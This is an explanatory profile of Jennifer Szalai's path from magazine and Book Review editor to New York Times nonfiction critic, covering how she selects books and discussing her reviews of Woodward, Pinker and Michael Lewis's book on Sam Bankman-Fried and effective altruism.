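# Jennifer Szalai: from magazine editor to New York Times nonfiction book critic

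## How did Jennifer Szalai become a New York Times book critic?

Jennifer Szalai is a Canadian-born critic who reviews nonfiction for The New York Times. She began in January 2018. Before that, she worked mainly as an editor of reviews, first at Harper's Magazine, an American monthly, and then at The New York Times Book Review, the paper's weekly books section.

A staff critic at the Times writes regular reviews under the critic's own name, while an editor at the Book Review chooses books, finds an outside writer for each one and edits the reviews. Gilbert Cruz, who took over the section in 2022, told DeGregorio (2023), in the Poets & Writers interview *Q&A*, that freelancers, authors and academics write most of the reviews in the Sunday paper, while the staff critics write about whatever interests them. An editor's own opinion of a book counts when the section decides whether to cover it,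 but after that the editor has to defer to the reviewer. Cruz described editors who assign a book they love, get back a review by someone who hates it, and run the review anyway because they asked for that person's judgment. Readers come to a critic for the critic's opinions, but an editor can shape a books section for years without readers learning what the editor thinks of a single title.

While Szalai was an editor, the Book Review's editors and the Times's critics were also in separate departments. Pamela Paul, who then ran the Book Review, said in December 2016 that it had "no staff critics" and that "we are all editors", according to Literary Hub's *10 Things You Didn't Know About How the NY Times Book Review*. The critics wrote for the daily paper, so Szalai had to change both her job and her department to become one, though the same boss ended up overseeing both.

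### First reviews and Harper's

Szalai studied political science and peace and conflict studies at the University of Toronto, then took a master's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics. Soon afterwards, she began writing criticism on the side. She told Taeckens (2021), in *Reviewers & Critics*, that she wrote a few reviews for Quill & Quire, a Canadian book magazine, before getting an assignment from the New Statesman, a British political magazine, which also ran a couple of her essays. She wrote these pieces late at night or in the morning before going to the office. She did not think reviewing for a living was realistic. She knew that full-time critics still existed, but the job seemed to her "like something from the 1950s", and editing let her stay close to the work while holding what sounded like a proper profession.

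Szalai started as a fact checker at Harper's in 2001 and rose to senior editor, in charge of the magazine's reviews section. Adweek's *Two Editors Have Left Harper's*, which draws on a Times blog, reports that she started as an intern about ten years before she left in 2010. Both accounts could be right if the internship led to the fact-checking job, which would be an ordinary way into a magazine.

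The Harper's section was an unusual place to learn to edit reviews, because its pieces were hardly reviews in the newspaper sense. Szalai described them to Taeckens as long, discursive essays that covered ideas, arguments and the course of an artist's career as well as the books. For each monthly issue, she edited two 4,000-word essays and the New Books column.

Szalai left Harper's in March 2010. Fitzgerald (2010), in *Some rats are going, most rats are staying*, relayed the news from an interview that Paul Ford, the magazine's web editor, had given to the website The Awl. Ford quit the same week. After speaking to Szalai, the Times blog reported that she left to work on her own writing, and her next few years are consistent with that. Turmoil at Harper's may also have played some part. The magazine had abruptly fired its editor, Roger Hodge, in January, and later in the year two more senior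 editors, Bill Wasik and Luke Mitchell, decided to go, which by Adweek's count left a single senior editor on the staff.

She spent those years freelancing as a writer and editor. The Nation's *Jennifer Szalai*, the American political weekly's page of her work, lists a November 2011 essay on Dwight Macdonald, the mid-century critic who worried that middlebrow culture, or "Midcult", was overwhelming high culture. The magazine's summary calls that panic "less prescient than misplaced". She also wrote a May 2012 essay on *The Conflict*, in which the French intellectual Elisabeth Badinter attacks American ideas of mothering, and a November 2013 essay on what it means to be poor in the United States. These essays start from books and argue about politics and society, much like the work she had edited at Harper's. Over the years she also wrote for the London Review of Books, the Economist, Slate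 and The New Yorker's website, among others, and taught journalism and criticism at New York University and Columbia.

### Editing at the Times, 2012 to 2017

Szalai worked at the Book Review twice before she became a critic. According to Business Standard's *Jennifer Szalai*, an author page at an Indian newspaper that runs her reviews, she joined the Book Review in 2012 as a preview editor and later spent a short time in the Opinion section, assigning and editing pieces. Taeckens places her in Opinion in the fall of 2013. She returned to editing reviews in 2014 and stayed until the end of 2017. Her two periods there explain why Georgetown University's *Jennifer Szalai*, a speaker biography, has her joining the paper in 2012, while Taeckens counts only the four years from 2014 to 2017 at the Book Review.

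Cruz told DeGregorio that a preview editor reads the first fifty or one hundred pages of a forthcoming book, decides whether the section should review it, and lists possible reviewers. The editor then approaches them, which can take one attempt or five. Szalai described much the same duties from 2014. She went through the books she had been given, picked the ones worth covering, proposed reviewers, assigned the reviews, and edited them. Her 2012 position and her work after 2014 therefore look like versions of the same job, separated by a period in Opinion, although her responsibilities had probably grown by the end.

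In the fall of 2013, while working as an editor in Opinion, Szalai was also a columnist for Bookends, a feature on the back page of the Book Review in which two writers each reflected on a literary question. Paul had introduced it after becoming editor of the section that year. The Nation published Szalai's essay on poverty that November. Her later move from editor to critic was a smaller change than it might seem, because she had never stopped writing for long.

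When Szalai returned to reviews, she had to work much faster than she had at Harper's. She told Taeckens that she often edited three to five pieces a week, while also assigning reviews and going through galleys, the advance copies that publishers send out. That is roughly 13 to 22 pieces a month, compared with two essays and a column at Harper's. The pieces were presumably much shorter, so the total word count may not have risen as steeply, but each one required her to assess another book and to find and edit another writer. She also had to learn the Book Review's established way of working, even though she had run a reviews section before. She said she realized only then "what an absolute luxury" the month at Harper's had been. The staff sharing the work was not large either; Paul told Poets & Writers that the section had about sixteen people.

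Szalai handled both fiction and nonfiction in these years. She began specializing in nonfiction only when she became a critic. Paul later said she edited "literary fiction and nonfiction reviews", and according to the Georgetown biography, she assigned both. She also edited Bookends, a feature she had once written for, and several of the section's best-known columnists.

### How a place opened in 2017

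The changes that led to Szalai's appointment began in the summer of 2016, when Dean Baquet, the executive editor of the Times, put Paul in charge of all the paper's book coverage. Paul had joined the paper in 2011 as children's book editor and had edited the Sunday section since 2013. She now also oversaw the daily reviews and the reporting on publishing. Publishers Weekly reported that Baquet told the staff the change would remove the barriers between the Sunday section and the daily reviews. Under the existing model, critics who regularly reviewed for the daily paper could not write for the cover of the Book Review. Paul, who already ran the section where Szalai worked, was now in charge of the critics as well.

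Paul's department was growing in April 2017. The Times was adding staff and starting three features, including a column that looked at contemporary issues through recent and older books, according to The Millions' *New York Times Broadens Book Coverage* (2017). Then Michiko Kakutani, the best-known of the critics, left. She had joined the Times as a culture reporter in 1979, become a book critic in 1983 and won a Pulitzer Prize in 1998. Paul wrote to the staff that it was "hard to imagine a more seismic change". The paper did not name a new chief critic then, but it added Parul Sehgal to its team of daily critics. According to Publishers Weekly, Sehgal was a senior editor and columnist at the Book Review and had arrived at the Times in 2012, the same year as Szalai.

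Szalai's opening came from the departure of another critic, Jennifer Senior, not directly from Kakutani's. When the Times hired Senior, a former staff writer at New York magazine, as a daily critic, its culture editor said she would focus on nonfiction, according to EarlyWord's *The NYT's New Daily Book Critic*. Late in 2017, Senior decided to return to long-form journalism for the paper. The vacant post was therefore already a nonfiction one, which probably explains why Szalai doesn't review novels, though she had worked on them as an editor.

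Cader (2017), in *Szalai to Become Nonfiction Book Critic at NYT*, reported the appointment on 11 December and included parts of Paul's note to the staff. Paul wrote that one sometimes searches far and wide for the ideal candidate and finds the best one "sitting right across from you". She called Szalai "one of the most stylish, incisive, original writers on books, politics and culture today". An employer can be expected to praise its own choice, so Paul's specific reasons are more informative. She cited Szalai's range, describing a mind open to books on politics, foreign policy, government, social sciences, economics, science, technology, business and the arts. Szalai had studied subjects close to the first few in Toronto and London, but would have had to learn about the rest as a reader, writer and editor. Paul also thought her "accustomed to negotiating between different viewpoints", and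 connected this with an upbringing between cultures.

Szalai's other qualification was her experience at the Book Review. Shelf Awareness' *Jennifer Szalai Is New NYT Nonfiction Critic* quotes Paul's remark that Szalai, like her new colleagues Sehgal and Dwight Garner, was coming to the job directly from an editor's post there. This suggests that the Times under Paul regarded years of choosing and editing other people's reviews as good preparation for writing them, perhaps because colleagues can observe an editor's judgment closely. But three critics are a small group from which to infer a policy, and Senior, whom Szalai replaced, had come from a magazine. Quill & Quire, which had published some of Szalai's first reviews, also reported her appointment.

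She started in January 2018. The separation between critics and editors ended only gradually, well after Baquet had announced that it would. Cruz, who succeeded Paul in 2022, began treating everyone on the books desk as part of the Book Review. Publishers Weekly's *The New York Times Book Review Mixes It Up* (2023) put that team at more than 20 editors, critics and reporters. In 2023 Cruz told DeGregorio that the Sunday section had begun running the staff critics' reviews for the first time. Szalai, who had left the Book Review to become a critic, was therefore part of it again without having changed jobs. Cruz listed her that year as one of five staff critics, with Garner, Alexandra Jacobs, Molly Young and A. O. Scott. She still held the job in May 2026, when Business Standard described her as a nonfiction critic for the Times and the latest of her reviews on its page was dated 26 April.

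## What does Szalai review, and how are the books chosen?

Szalai mostly picks her own books, within limits set by her colleagues' choices and the publishers' schedules. She can take on far fewer books as a critic than she could as an editor, when she was looking for books that other people could review. She described this process to Taeckens in the spring of 2021, about three years into the job, so her figures date from then.

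### From galley to review

Before the pandemic, Szalai received about thirty to fifty galleys a week. She wrote one review a week, usually of a single book and occasionally of two together, so she passed over most of the books she received. During the pandemic, the printed galleys stopped for months and almost everything came by email. Some publishers sent her links to electronic copies, and she often found it helpful to be able to look at a book without having to request it.

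The three daily critics in 2021 were Szalai, Parul Sehgal and Dwight Garner. About three months ahead, each gave their editor, John Williams, a list of books they might like to review. The lists changed when two critics wanted the same book or someone had second thoughts, and they changed more during the pandemic because publishers kept moving publication dates. In a typical week, Szalai dipped into and skimmed many books. Once she committed to one, she read it to the end, then went through it again, typing up her notes.

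Planning three months ahead is harder with embargoed books, which publishers hold back until close to publication, usually to stop the news in them from leaking. Szalai had reviewed a number of these, and sometimes the critics didn't see the text until late. She said "exciting" was one way to describe the process. Publishers often embargo political memoirs and inside accounts of the White House, so her political reviews are probably among her most hurried.

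Taeckens asked Szalai whether admiring blurbs, a large advance or a relationship with an editor or publicist ever made her more interested in a book. She said she hoped not, but that she would probably be curious about a book if enough people she trusted said it was going to be big. She added that curiosity doesn't necessarily lead to praise. She also tries to look beyond the largest publishers, and has reviewed books from Polity, the Feminist Press and the university presses of Texas and California.

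The team has changed since then. In the fall of 2021, The New York Times' *Staff News From Books* announced that Molly Young, from New York magazine, and Alexandra Jacobs, from the paper's own Styles desk, would join Garner and Szalai as staff critics. Sehgal was no longer on the list. A. O. Scott had joined them by 2023. In December 2025, Garner, Jacobs and Szalai were the critics on the Book Review's podcast for The New York Times' *Our Book Critics on Their 2025 in Reading* (2025), though Young and Scott may still have been staff critics who didn't take part.

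A change of policy probably matters more to authors. The Times used to have two different critics review some books. It had stopped by 2023 because Gilbert Cruz, the Book Review's editor, thought the practice "sends a mixed message to the reader", according to Publishers Weekly. An author whom Szalai pans can no longer expect a second review in the Times.

### The range of subjects

In 2021, Taeckens described Szalai as having a distinct bent toward political books and books about contemporary social issues. That bent is hard to measure. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, lists twenty of her reviews between June 2022 and April 2026, or about two hundred weeks. If she kept up her pace of one review a week, that is only about a tenth of what she wrote, and the newspaper chose them for its own readers. The list does show how widely she reads, though its dates are when the reviews were reprinted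 in India, not when they first appeared in New York.

Several of the 2022 reviews are about science and history. In July, the paper reprinted her review of *An Immense World*, in which the science writer Ed Yong describes how animals perceive their surroundings. Szalai called it "quite a joy to read" in a comment that Tertulia's *Jennifer Szalai Book Recommendations & Book Mentions* reproduces, and she liked that Yong treats animals as animals instead of asking how they relate to people. In November, she reviewed *G-Man*, the Yale historian Beverly Gage's biography of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for nearly half a century, and found it "revelatory". The same month, she reviewed a history of measurement built on the claim that the story of measuring things is the story of civilization. She wrote that this sounded like irritating hyperbole but conceded that it was true in this case.

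The urgency of a subject also sometimes shapes her advice to readers. In July 2023 she called a book about global warming "propulsive" and said people should race through it, because the planet is burning and time is running out. Reviewing *Atoms and Ashes*, Serhii Plokhy's history of nuclear disasters, she noted that some people promote nuclear power as the obvious solution to climate change, but she thought this "sobering history" a reason to examine the trade-offs closely.

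In late 2025 she reviewed Kamala Harris's account of the 2024 election and a book on the intellectuals of the MAGA movement. That autumn she also called *38 Londres Street*, by the lawyer Philippe Sands, "marvellous and absorbing". The book is about the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and its central theme is impunity.

Two of Szalai's reviews from the spring of 2026 deal with very large political and economic arguments. In March, she reviewed a history of capitalism by Jackson, an economic historian at Berkeley. She noted that he is a critic of capitalism and defines it as a system that turns things such as labor and land into assets for market exchange. A historian who defined capitalism as trade would have to start much earlier, because people have traded goods for thousands of years.

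*Israel: What Went Wrong?*, by Omer Bartov, followed in April. Bartov is a historian of the Holocaust who was born on a kibbutz and fought in the Israeli army in 1973. He argues that Zionism began as a movement to free European Jews from oppression and became a state ideology of ethnic nationalism, and he calls Israel's conduct in Gaza genocide. Szalai found the book "clear, sober, and deliberate", according to extracts in *Omer Bartov* (Bengtsson, 2026). She wrote that Bartov understands his subject both as a historian and from the inside, and that he draws on personal anecdotes and some literary criticism. She also called the book mournful and highlighted his point that "too many possibilities have been kept off the table". The extracts come from a page of praise for the book, so they are unlikely to include any reservations she had.

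### Szalai on Bob Woodward's *Rage*

Szalai's review of *Rage* shows in more detail how she tests an author's or publisher's claims. Bob Woodward, the Washington Post reporter famous for uncovering the Watergate scandal, published *Rage*, his second book on Donald Trump's presidency, in September 2020. Trump had given him seventeen interviews.

In the extract printed by Book Marks, a website that collects reviews, Szalai began with the dust jacket's promise of "an utterly vivid window into Trump's mind". She compared the reader to someone hunting for an apartment in New York, who learns that a window can only be so vivid if it looks out onto an air shaft. The Trump of the book was impetuous and self-aggrandizing, she wrote, and so "immediately recognizable" to anyone who had been paying the slightest attention. She accepted that Woodward had access to Trump, but by her account it had mostly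 confirmed what the public already knew.

She made a similar complaint about the book's structure. Half of it read to her like a typical Woodward narrative, in which "very serious men" do their duty and try to keep the president focused. She found this tedious until Trump came in. Woodward concludes that Trump is the wrong man for the job, which Szalai thought could surprise nobody except perhaps Woodward.

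With these objections, Szalai was asking how much a reader would learn, not disputing Woodward's facts. That test is fair for a book sold on its insight but less fair for one meant as a record. Another reviewer on Book Marks judged *Rage* "on its own terms" and considered it an important contribution to documenting the presidency. A third questioned the evidence, asking whether the officials in the book had really been as naive as they appear, whether they had pretended to be, or whether Woodward had made them look that way.

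Like Szalai, other critics found Woodward's book stale, and some were harsher. The Los Angeles Times review (2020) said his prose has "the mouthfeel of gravel". Szalai's review stood out more for how she made her case. On 10 September, five days before the book went on sale, Frank Rich called her review a "Didion-worthy dissection" in New York magazine.

The compliment refers to the American essayist Joan Didion, who wrote in The New York Review of Books about *The Choice*, Woodward's book on the 1996 presidential campaign. Didion began with the day the book's embargo ended, when Woodward's own newspaper ran two front-page stories on what its editors considered its biggest news. O'Malley, in *The Books*, describes Didion as having "her knives out" and being, unusually for her, funny. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because both critics started with how other people were promoting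 Woodward's book before turning to its contents. But Rich was not a neutral judge, since he had spent decades at the Times as a critic and columnist, and his own article argued that *Rage* would not break through.

Szalai's later review of *The Courage to Be Free*, the 2023 book by Florida governor Ron DeSantis, seems to have worked in a similar way. The Times ran it under the headline "Preaching Freedom, Ron DeSantis Leads by Cracking Down".

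### Negative reviews and the quarrel over Pinker

When Taeckens asked whether negative reviews can be worthwhile, Szalai answered, "Oh, yes, absolutely." But she agreed with Garner's rule that a critic shouldn't tell readers why they should hate something they have never heard of. She thought a critic needed a reason to go after a book, and that hype was often that reason, since a middling book that might have gone unnoticed becomes a target once its publisher calls it "highly anticipated".

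Woodward was well known enough to meet Garner's test, and so was Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist whose *Enlightenment Now* Szalai reviewed on 28 February 2018, in her second month as a critic. Pinker uses dozens of graphs to argue that reason, science and humanism have made human life much better. Bill Gates called the book his favorite of all time. Szalai called it "disdainful and condescending", in a line quoted in the profile *Why Do People Love to Hate Steven Pinker*. The Times headline on her review summed up Pinker's message as humanity doing fine, then added, "Just Don't Ask About Individual Humans."

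Schneiderman (2018), a sympathetic blogger, writes in *Steven Pinker* that Szalai was also unimpressed by Pinker's habit of crediting his version of the Enlightenment with everything that has gone right in history and blaming its opponents for everything that has gone wrong.

Four days later, the British writer Sarah Bakewell reviewed the same book favorably on the front page of the Book Review. Cruz later ended this kind of double coverage. Bakewell mentioned a study, cited by Pinker, which found that people think a critic who pans a book is more competent than one who praises it, and said she would have to risk seeming less competent. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Pinker's, welcomed her review in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker gets plaudits in NYT Sunday Book Review* (2018). He accused the book's detractors in general of not reading it, not absorbing its data or rejecting it for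 ideological reasons. He didn't mention Szalai, and the accusation is too broad to be much evidence against any particular review.

Pinker's own reply was better. In Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he quoted the headline of Szalai's review without naming her, and called the review "ill-tempered" and its accusation "inside-out". In his view, looking at numbers is the compassionate way to deal with suffering because it counts every life equally, whereas people who rely on individual stories tend to favor victims who are nearby, photogenic or members of their own group. Numbers also show where suffering is worst and which measures reduce it, which reassures people that those measures are worth the effort.

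This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks statistics are callous in themselves, but it is less effective against a complaint about tone. A writer can be right that the average person is living longer and still be dismissive of people whose lives have got worse. Readers can only judge whether Pinker is dismissive by looking at how he writes about those people. The two seem to have left the argument there. Szalai told Taeckens in 2021 that other people's criticism had often tempered or enriched her strong opinions, but that she didn't believe it had ever switched her from panning a book to praising it, or the reverse.

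### Social media and the word "fascism"

Szalai has found social media useful for hearing about books long before they come out and for getting a sense of what people are arguing about. In 2020, she noticed a few people on social media saying that they had long hesitated to use the word "fascism" but that the time had come. She took this as a turning point, went back to the literature on fascism, and wrote about the word in a Critic's Notebook, an essay in which a Times critic can follow an idea without having to review a particular new book. She later praised Daniel Kehlmann's novel *The Director* for conveying how fascism "turns intimate" and spreads cruelty into the most ordinary dealings between people.

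She is warier of social media as a place to argue. She told Taeckens that much of the debate there is "emotionally exhilarating but not especially illuminating", and that the urge to react at once can feel overpowering. She feels it too, but generally resists it. For her, criticism often means slowing down to think through a first reaction. She doesn't want to lose that reaction, because she considers emotion necessary for judging a book, but she worries that social media can overstimulate it and "scramble our instincts". A weekly deadline limits how much she can slow down, particularly when an embargoed book arrives late.

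## How did effective altruism and AI enter Szalai's reviews, and what did Szalai say?

Effective altruism and artificial intelligence come up in Szalai's October 2023 review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried made a fortune in cryptocurrency, promised to give it away, and lost it when FTX, the exchange he ran, went bankrupt. He said he wanted the money partly to protect humanity from AI. Szalai thought Lewis was far too easy on Bankman-Fried, but she wrote much less about the ideas that Bankman-Fried claimed motivated him.

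### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good for others. Some members practice earning to give, taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI beyond human control.

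Much of the movement's moral outlook comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person one can help is a neighbor's child or a stranger ten thousand miles away. A donor who agrees has no special reason to favor a local charity and can compare causes. Effective altruists often do this by asking how large a problem is, how much of it extra money or work would solve, and how little other people are spending on it. Earning to give applies similar reasoning to careers. A trader who gives away most of a large salary might pay for several aid workers instead of becoming one.

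Longtermists extend this impartiality from distant places to distant times. According to Steele's *Longtermism* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the term in 2017. His argument has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive today, there could be vastly more of them, and what people do now can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

An example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose 80 trillion people may yet live. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 80 million expected lives. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, the same project would save 8,000 expected lives. Counting future people makes the project ten thousand times more valuable, enough to put it ahead of many charities that help people now.

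But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, or tell it apart from a one-in-a-trillion change, which would lower the total from 80 million expected lives to 80. A longtermist can reply that uncertainty is a reason to choose projects carefully, not to ignore the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill recommends actions that look good under many different assumptions, such as preparing for pandemics. Where people know less, as with advanced AI, he puts more weight on learning and keeping options open. A cheap enough project might also be worth doing for the 8,000 lives alone.

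### How FTX made effective altruism news

Steele wrote in December 2022 that longtermism had leapt from philosophical discussions to headlines that year. MacAskill's book came out in August to heavy media coverage and an endorsement from Elon Musk. The Times published his essay arguing for longtermism that month, and Ezra Klein interviewed him for a Times podcast. Times readers could therefore have come across a favorable account of longtermism before it was linked to a scandal.

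FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022. Crary (2023), a philosopher who co-edited a volume of critical essays on effective altruism, traces the movement's connection to Bankman-Fried to 2012, when MacAskill advised him, then an undergraduate at MIT, to earn to give. MacAskill later advised FTX's charitable Future Fund. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Crary calls MacAskill's main organization, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised.

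Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022) described Bankman-Fried as one of the movement's largest donors, whose money was now gone for good, and reported that other believers were reconsidering their views. It also connected the collapse with an older debate in philanthropy about when to make risky investments that might do no good. Longtermists face that question constantly, since most attempts to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe will turn out to have made no difference.

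After FTX collapsed, a critic could come across effective altruism without a special interest in moral philosophy. Technology and business were on the list of subjects when the Times appointed Szalai, and Taeckens added philosophy in 2021. A book about Bankman-Fried involved all three subjects. Like other Times critics, Szalai could propose the book herself, and a new one by Lewis was hard to overlook. He was famous enough that she could pan it without telling readers to hate a book they had never heard of.

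### The review of *Going Infinite*

The book came out on 3 October 2023, the day jury selection was due to begin in Bankman-Fried's fraud trial. The New York Times published Szalai's review a day earlier as *Even Michael Lewis Can't Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). She began with what readers usually enjoy in Lewis's books, including his comic timing and an unsung hero to root for, such as a dedicated public servant or an investor who sees through the hype.

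Bankman-Fried was supposed to be another of these heroes. A friend who was about to close a deal with him had asked Lewis to look into him. After first meeting Bankman-Fried at the end of 2021, Lewis was "totally sold" and told the friend to go ahead. Lewis recounts this with many exclamation points, which Szalai took as a sign that he was at least somewhat aware of how dumb his optimism now looked. Even so, she found "zombie traces" of the original hero story in the book.

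Bankman-Fried told Lewis at that first meeting that he needed "infinity dollars" to address existential risks, like an apocalypse started by AI. The contrast between his grand ambitions and his disheveled appearance intrigued Lewis, and Szalai pointed out that it intrigued many others too. In her view, the video games, unkempt hair and lack of eye contact became part of a billionaire's brand, helped along by his "supposed do-gooder intentions". She didn't discuss whether AI could cause an apocalypse, or what preventing one might cost.

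The phrase has some basis in longtermist arithmetic, absurd as it sounds. If a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth millions of lives, another cut always seems worth paying for, but only while more money keeps reducing the risk. Effective altruists look for neglected problems because they expect each extra dollar to achieve less once others have funded the most useful work. By that standard, there is a limit to what anyone should spend on AI risk, though it may be very high.

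Szalai's main factual dispute with Lewis was about what he could have noticed. He had traveled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based, in the months before the collapse. He writes that even in the last days of October 2022, someone could have ransacked the company's "jungle huts" without suspecting that anything was wrong. Szalai pointed out that a crypto crash had begun earlier that year. She also cited an April 2022 interview with Matt Levine of Bloomberg in which, by her account, Bankman-Fried all but admitted that the crypto industry was like a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. She found Lewis "stubbornly credulous" and recommended Zeke Faux's *Number Go Up*, another book on crypto, as shrewdly skeptical.

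Her two facts show that Lewis had good reasons to be suspicious, but not that he could have uncovered the fraud. An exchange can keep its customers' money safe even if its industry resembles a Ponzi scheme, and a crash in prices hurts honest firms too. Lewis was writing about what a search of FTX's premises would have turned up, and neither fact settles that. But he claimed that there was no sign of trouble at all, and a public interview six months earlier is a fair answer to that claim.

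Szalai also objected to how much space Lewis gave Bankman-Fried to air theories about the collapse and insist that his intentions had been pure. Former employees occasionally reply in the book. One says Bankman-Fried tried to make her believe it was an accounting error, and another says he let that employee go out and lie for him. Lewis says he kept probing but always learned less than he needed to know. Szalai thought this was a problem with his method. Observing unobtrusively is fine for many subjects, but she thought it a poor way to write about a billionaire charged with defrauding people who had trusted him.

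Szalai's best example of what Lewis failed to question was Bankman-Fried's plan to pay Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. Bankman-Fried was so worried about Donald Trump that he intended to give McConnell between $15 million and $30 million to defeat the "Trumpier" candidates in Senate races. Szalai responded, "Thirty million? To Mitch McConnell? To save democracy?" She added that Bankman-Fried also said he had heard Trump might sit out the next election for $5 billion. She thought Lewis was too attached to Bankman-Fried to ask such questions.

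She was equally unimpressed by the ending, in which Bankman-Fried's frightened parents buy a German shepherd trained to kill on command. They learn the German commands but their son doesn't, and Lewis remarks that it would have been very like him to be eaten by his own guard dog. Szalai wondered whether this was a metaphor, a joke, or a comparison between the dog and the former employees who were expected to testify. She ended instead with Christina Rolle, the chief financial regulator in the Bahamas, who told Lewis it wasn't hard to see that Bankman-Fried was playing people "like a board game".

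Rolle's remark and the employees' accounts come from Lewis's reporting, so Szalai's case against Bankman-Fried depends a good deal on evidence that Lewis collected. This allows a more favorable reading of *Going Infinite*. Lewis may have been too fond of Bankman-Fried, but he recorded enough for readers to reach a harsher judgment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), published two days after Szalai's review, found "unflattering glimpses" of Bankman-Fried's philanthropy in the same book. But Lewis chose the hero's story and the comic ending. Szalai concluded that he "knows how to write a happy story, not a tragic one", and she was right to judge him on those choices.

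On 2 November, the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. The verdict supported Szalai's impatience with his excuses, but it couldn't settle how much Lewis, with his inside access, should have noticed.

### "Humanity" and individual people

Szalai came closest to criticizing the ideas behind effective altruism when she wrote that Bankman-Fried cares a lot about "humanity" but little about individual humans, and quoted him: "I guess I should care the same amount about everyone." The sentence comes in a list of his oddities, between his contempt for Shakespeare and his belief that fault is just a construct of human society. The shortened version in Business Standard, Szalai's *Bankman-Fried* (2023), omits this whole passage but keeps her case against Lewis.

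The headline on her 2018 review of Steven Pinker draws a similar contrast, with humanity doing fine so long as nobody asks about individual humans. Szalai may not have written the headline, but the complaint in both places is about people who think in totals. She seems to like abstract ideas better when an author gives them some practical content. In 2024, she reviewed Daniel Chandler's book on using the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to repair democracy. She credited Chandler with keeping it out of "the airy realm of wistful abstraction", according to the reprint listed by Business Standard.

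Her sentence is persuasive as a description of Bankman-Fried, whose "I guess" sounds like someone reciting a rule, but it would need more support as an objection to effective altruism. Caring equally about everyone is close to what Singer recommends, and it needn't mean caring little about anyone. Critics doubt that people can manage this in practice, and some effective altruists have said things that critics can cite. In a 2015 debate, MacAskill considered a burning building that contained a child and a Picasso, and said that an effective altruist should save the painting, sell it and donate the proceeds. He later endorsed a more qualified version, in which people do as much good as they can without violating other obligations, such as any duty to help those nearby. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that many effective altruists feel more dismay at the suffering of strangers than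 many other people do. If he is right, the coldness Szalai noticed in Bankman-Fried is not typical of the movement.

Other writers blamed the movement more directly. In *Ineffective altruism*, written during the trial, Malik (2023) argued that effective altruists dismiss collective action for social change in favor of individual action. He wrote that this inevitably gives inordinate power to the richest and turns people like Bankman-Fried into heroes. Supporters reply that changing whole systems is compatible with their aims, but Malik thought the movement behaved differently in practice. Szalai also objected to Bankman-Fried being treated as a hero, but she blamed Lewis for it.

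She also doubted that Bankman-Fried meant what he said. She described him as "positioning himself" as a different kind of crypto guy, and included effective altruism as part of that image, along with his vegan diet and the beanbag chair he slept on. About six months before the collapse, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by more than 200 major philanthropists to give away at least half their fortunes. Axios had already reported in 2022 that he professed his belief in effective altruism largely for selfish reasons.

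How much the scandal counts against effective altruism depends partly on whether Bankman-Fried was sincere about it. If he was pretending, his crimes reveal little about what sincere believers would probably do, though they still show that the movement was too ready to trust a rich donor. If he was sincere, critics can ask whether people who think they need unlimited money to save humanity become more willing to gamble with other people's savings. Szalai didn't pursue that question in the review, and presented effective altruism mostly as the reason Bankman-Fried gave for getting rich.

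### AI books and other Times reviewers

In *Going Infinite*, AI is one of the causes that Bankman-Fried wanted to fund. The Times has given at least one major book about AI itself to an outside writer. In 2025, the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like current methods. This is the existential risk behind "infinity dollars", and Yudkowsky and Soares have worked on it for years. Szalai writes one review a week, so she couldn't cover every important book on the subject.

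The Times also praised a book that attacks this way of thinking, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. A bookseller's description quotes the paper as calling it "smart and wonderfully readable" but doesn't name the reviewer, so the praise can't be credited to Szalai. Becker, a science journalist, examines the future that some technology billionaires want, in which trillions of people live in space, functionally immortal and served by superintelligent AIs. The description presents these ambitions as a matter of oligarchic power rather than preparation for the future.

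Business Standard, an Indian newspaper that reprints Szalai's reviews, lists twenty of them up to April 2026, and none is of a book about AI. The closest is probably her March 2024 review of Cal Newport's *Slow Productivity*. Newport is a computer science professor at Georgetown, but the book is about managing busyness. The list covers only a small part of her work, so she may well have reviewed an AI book that the newspaper didn't reprint.
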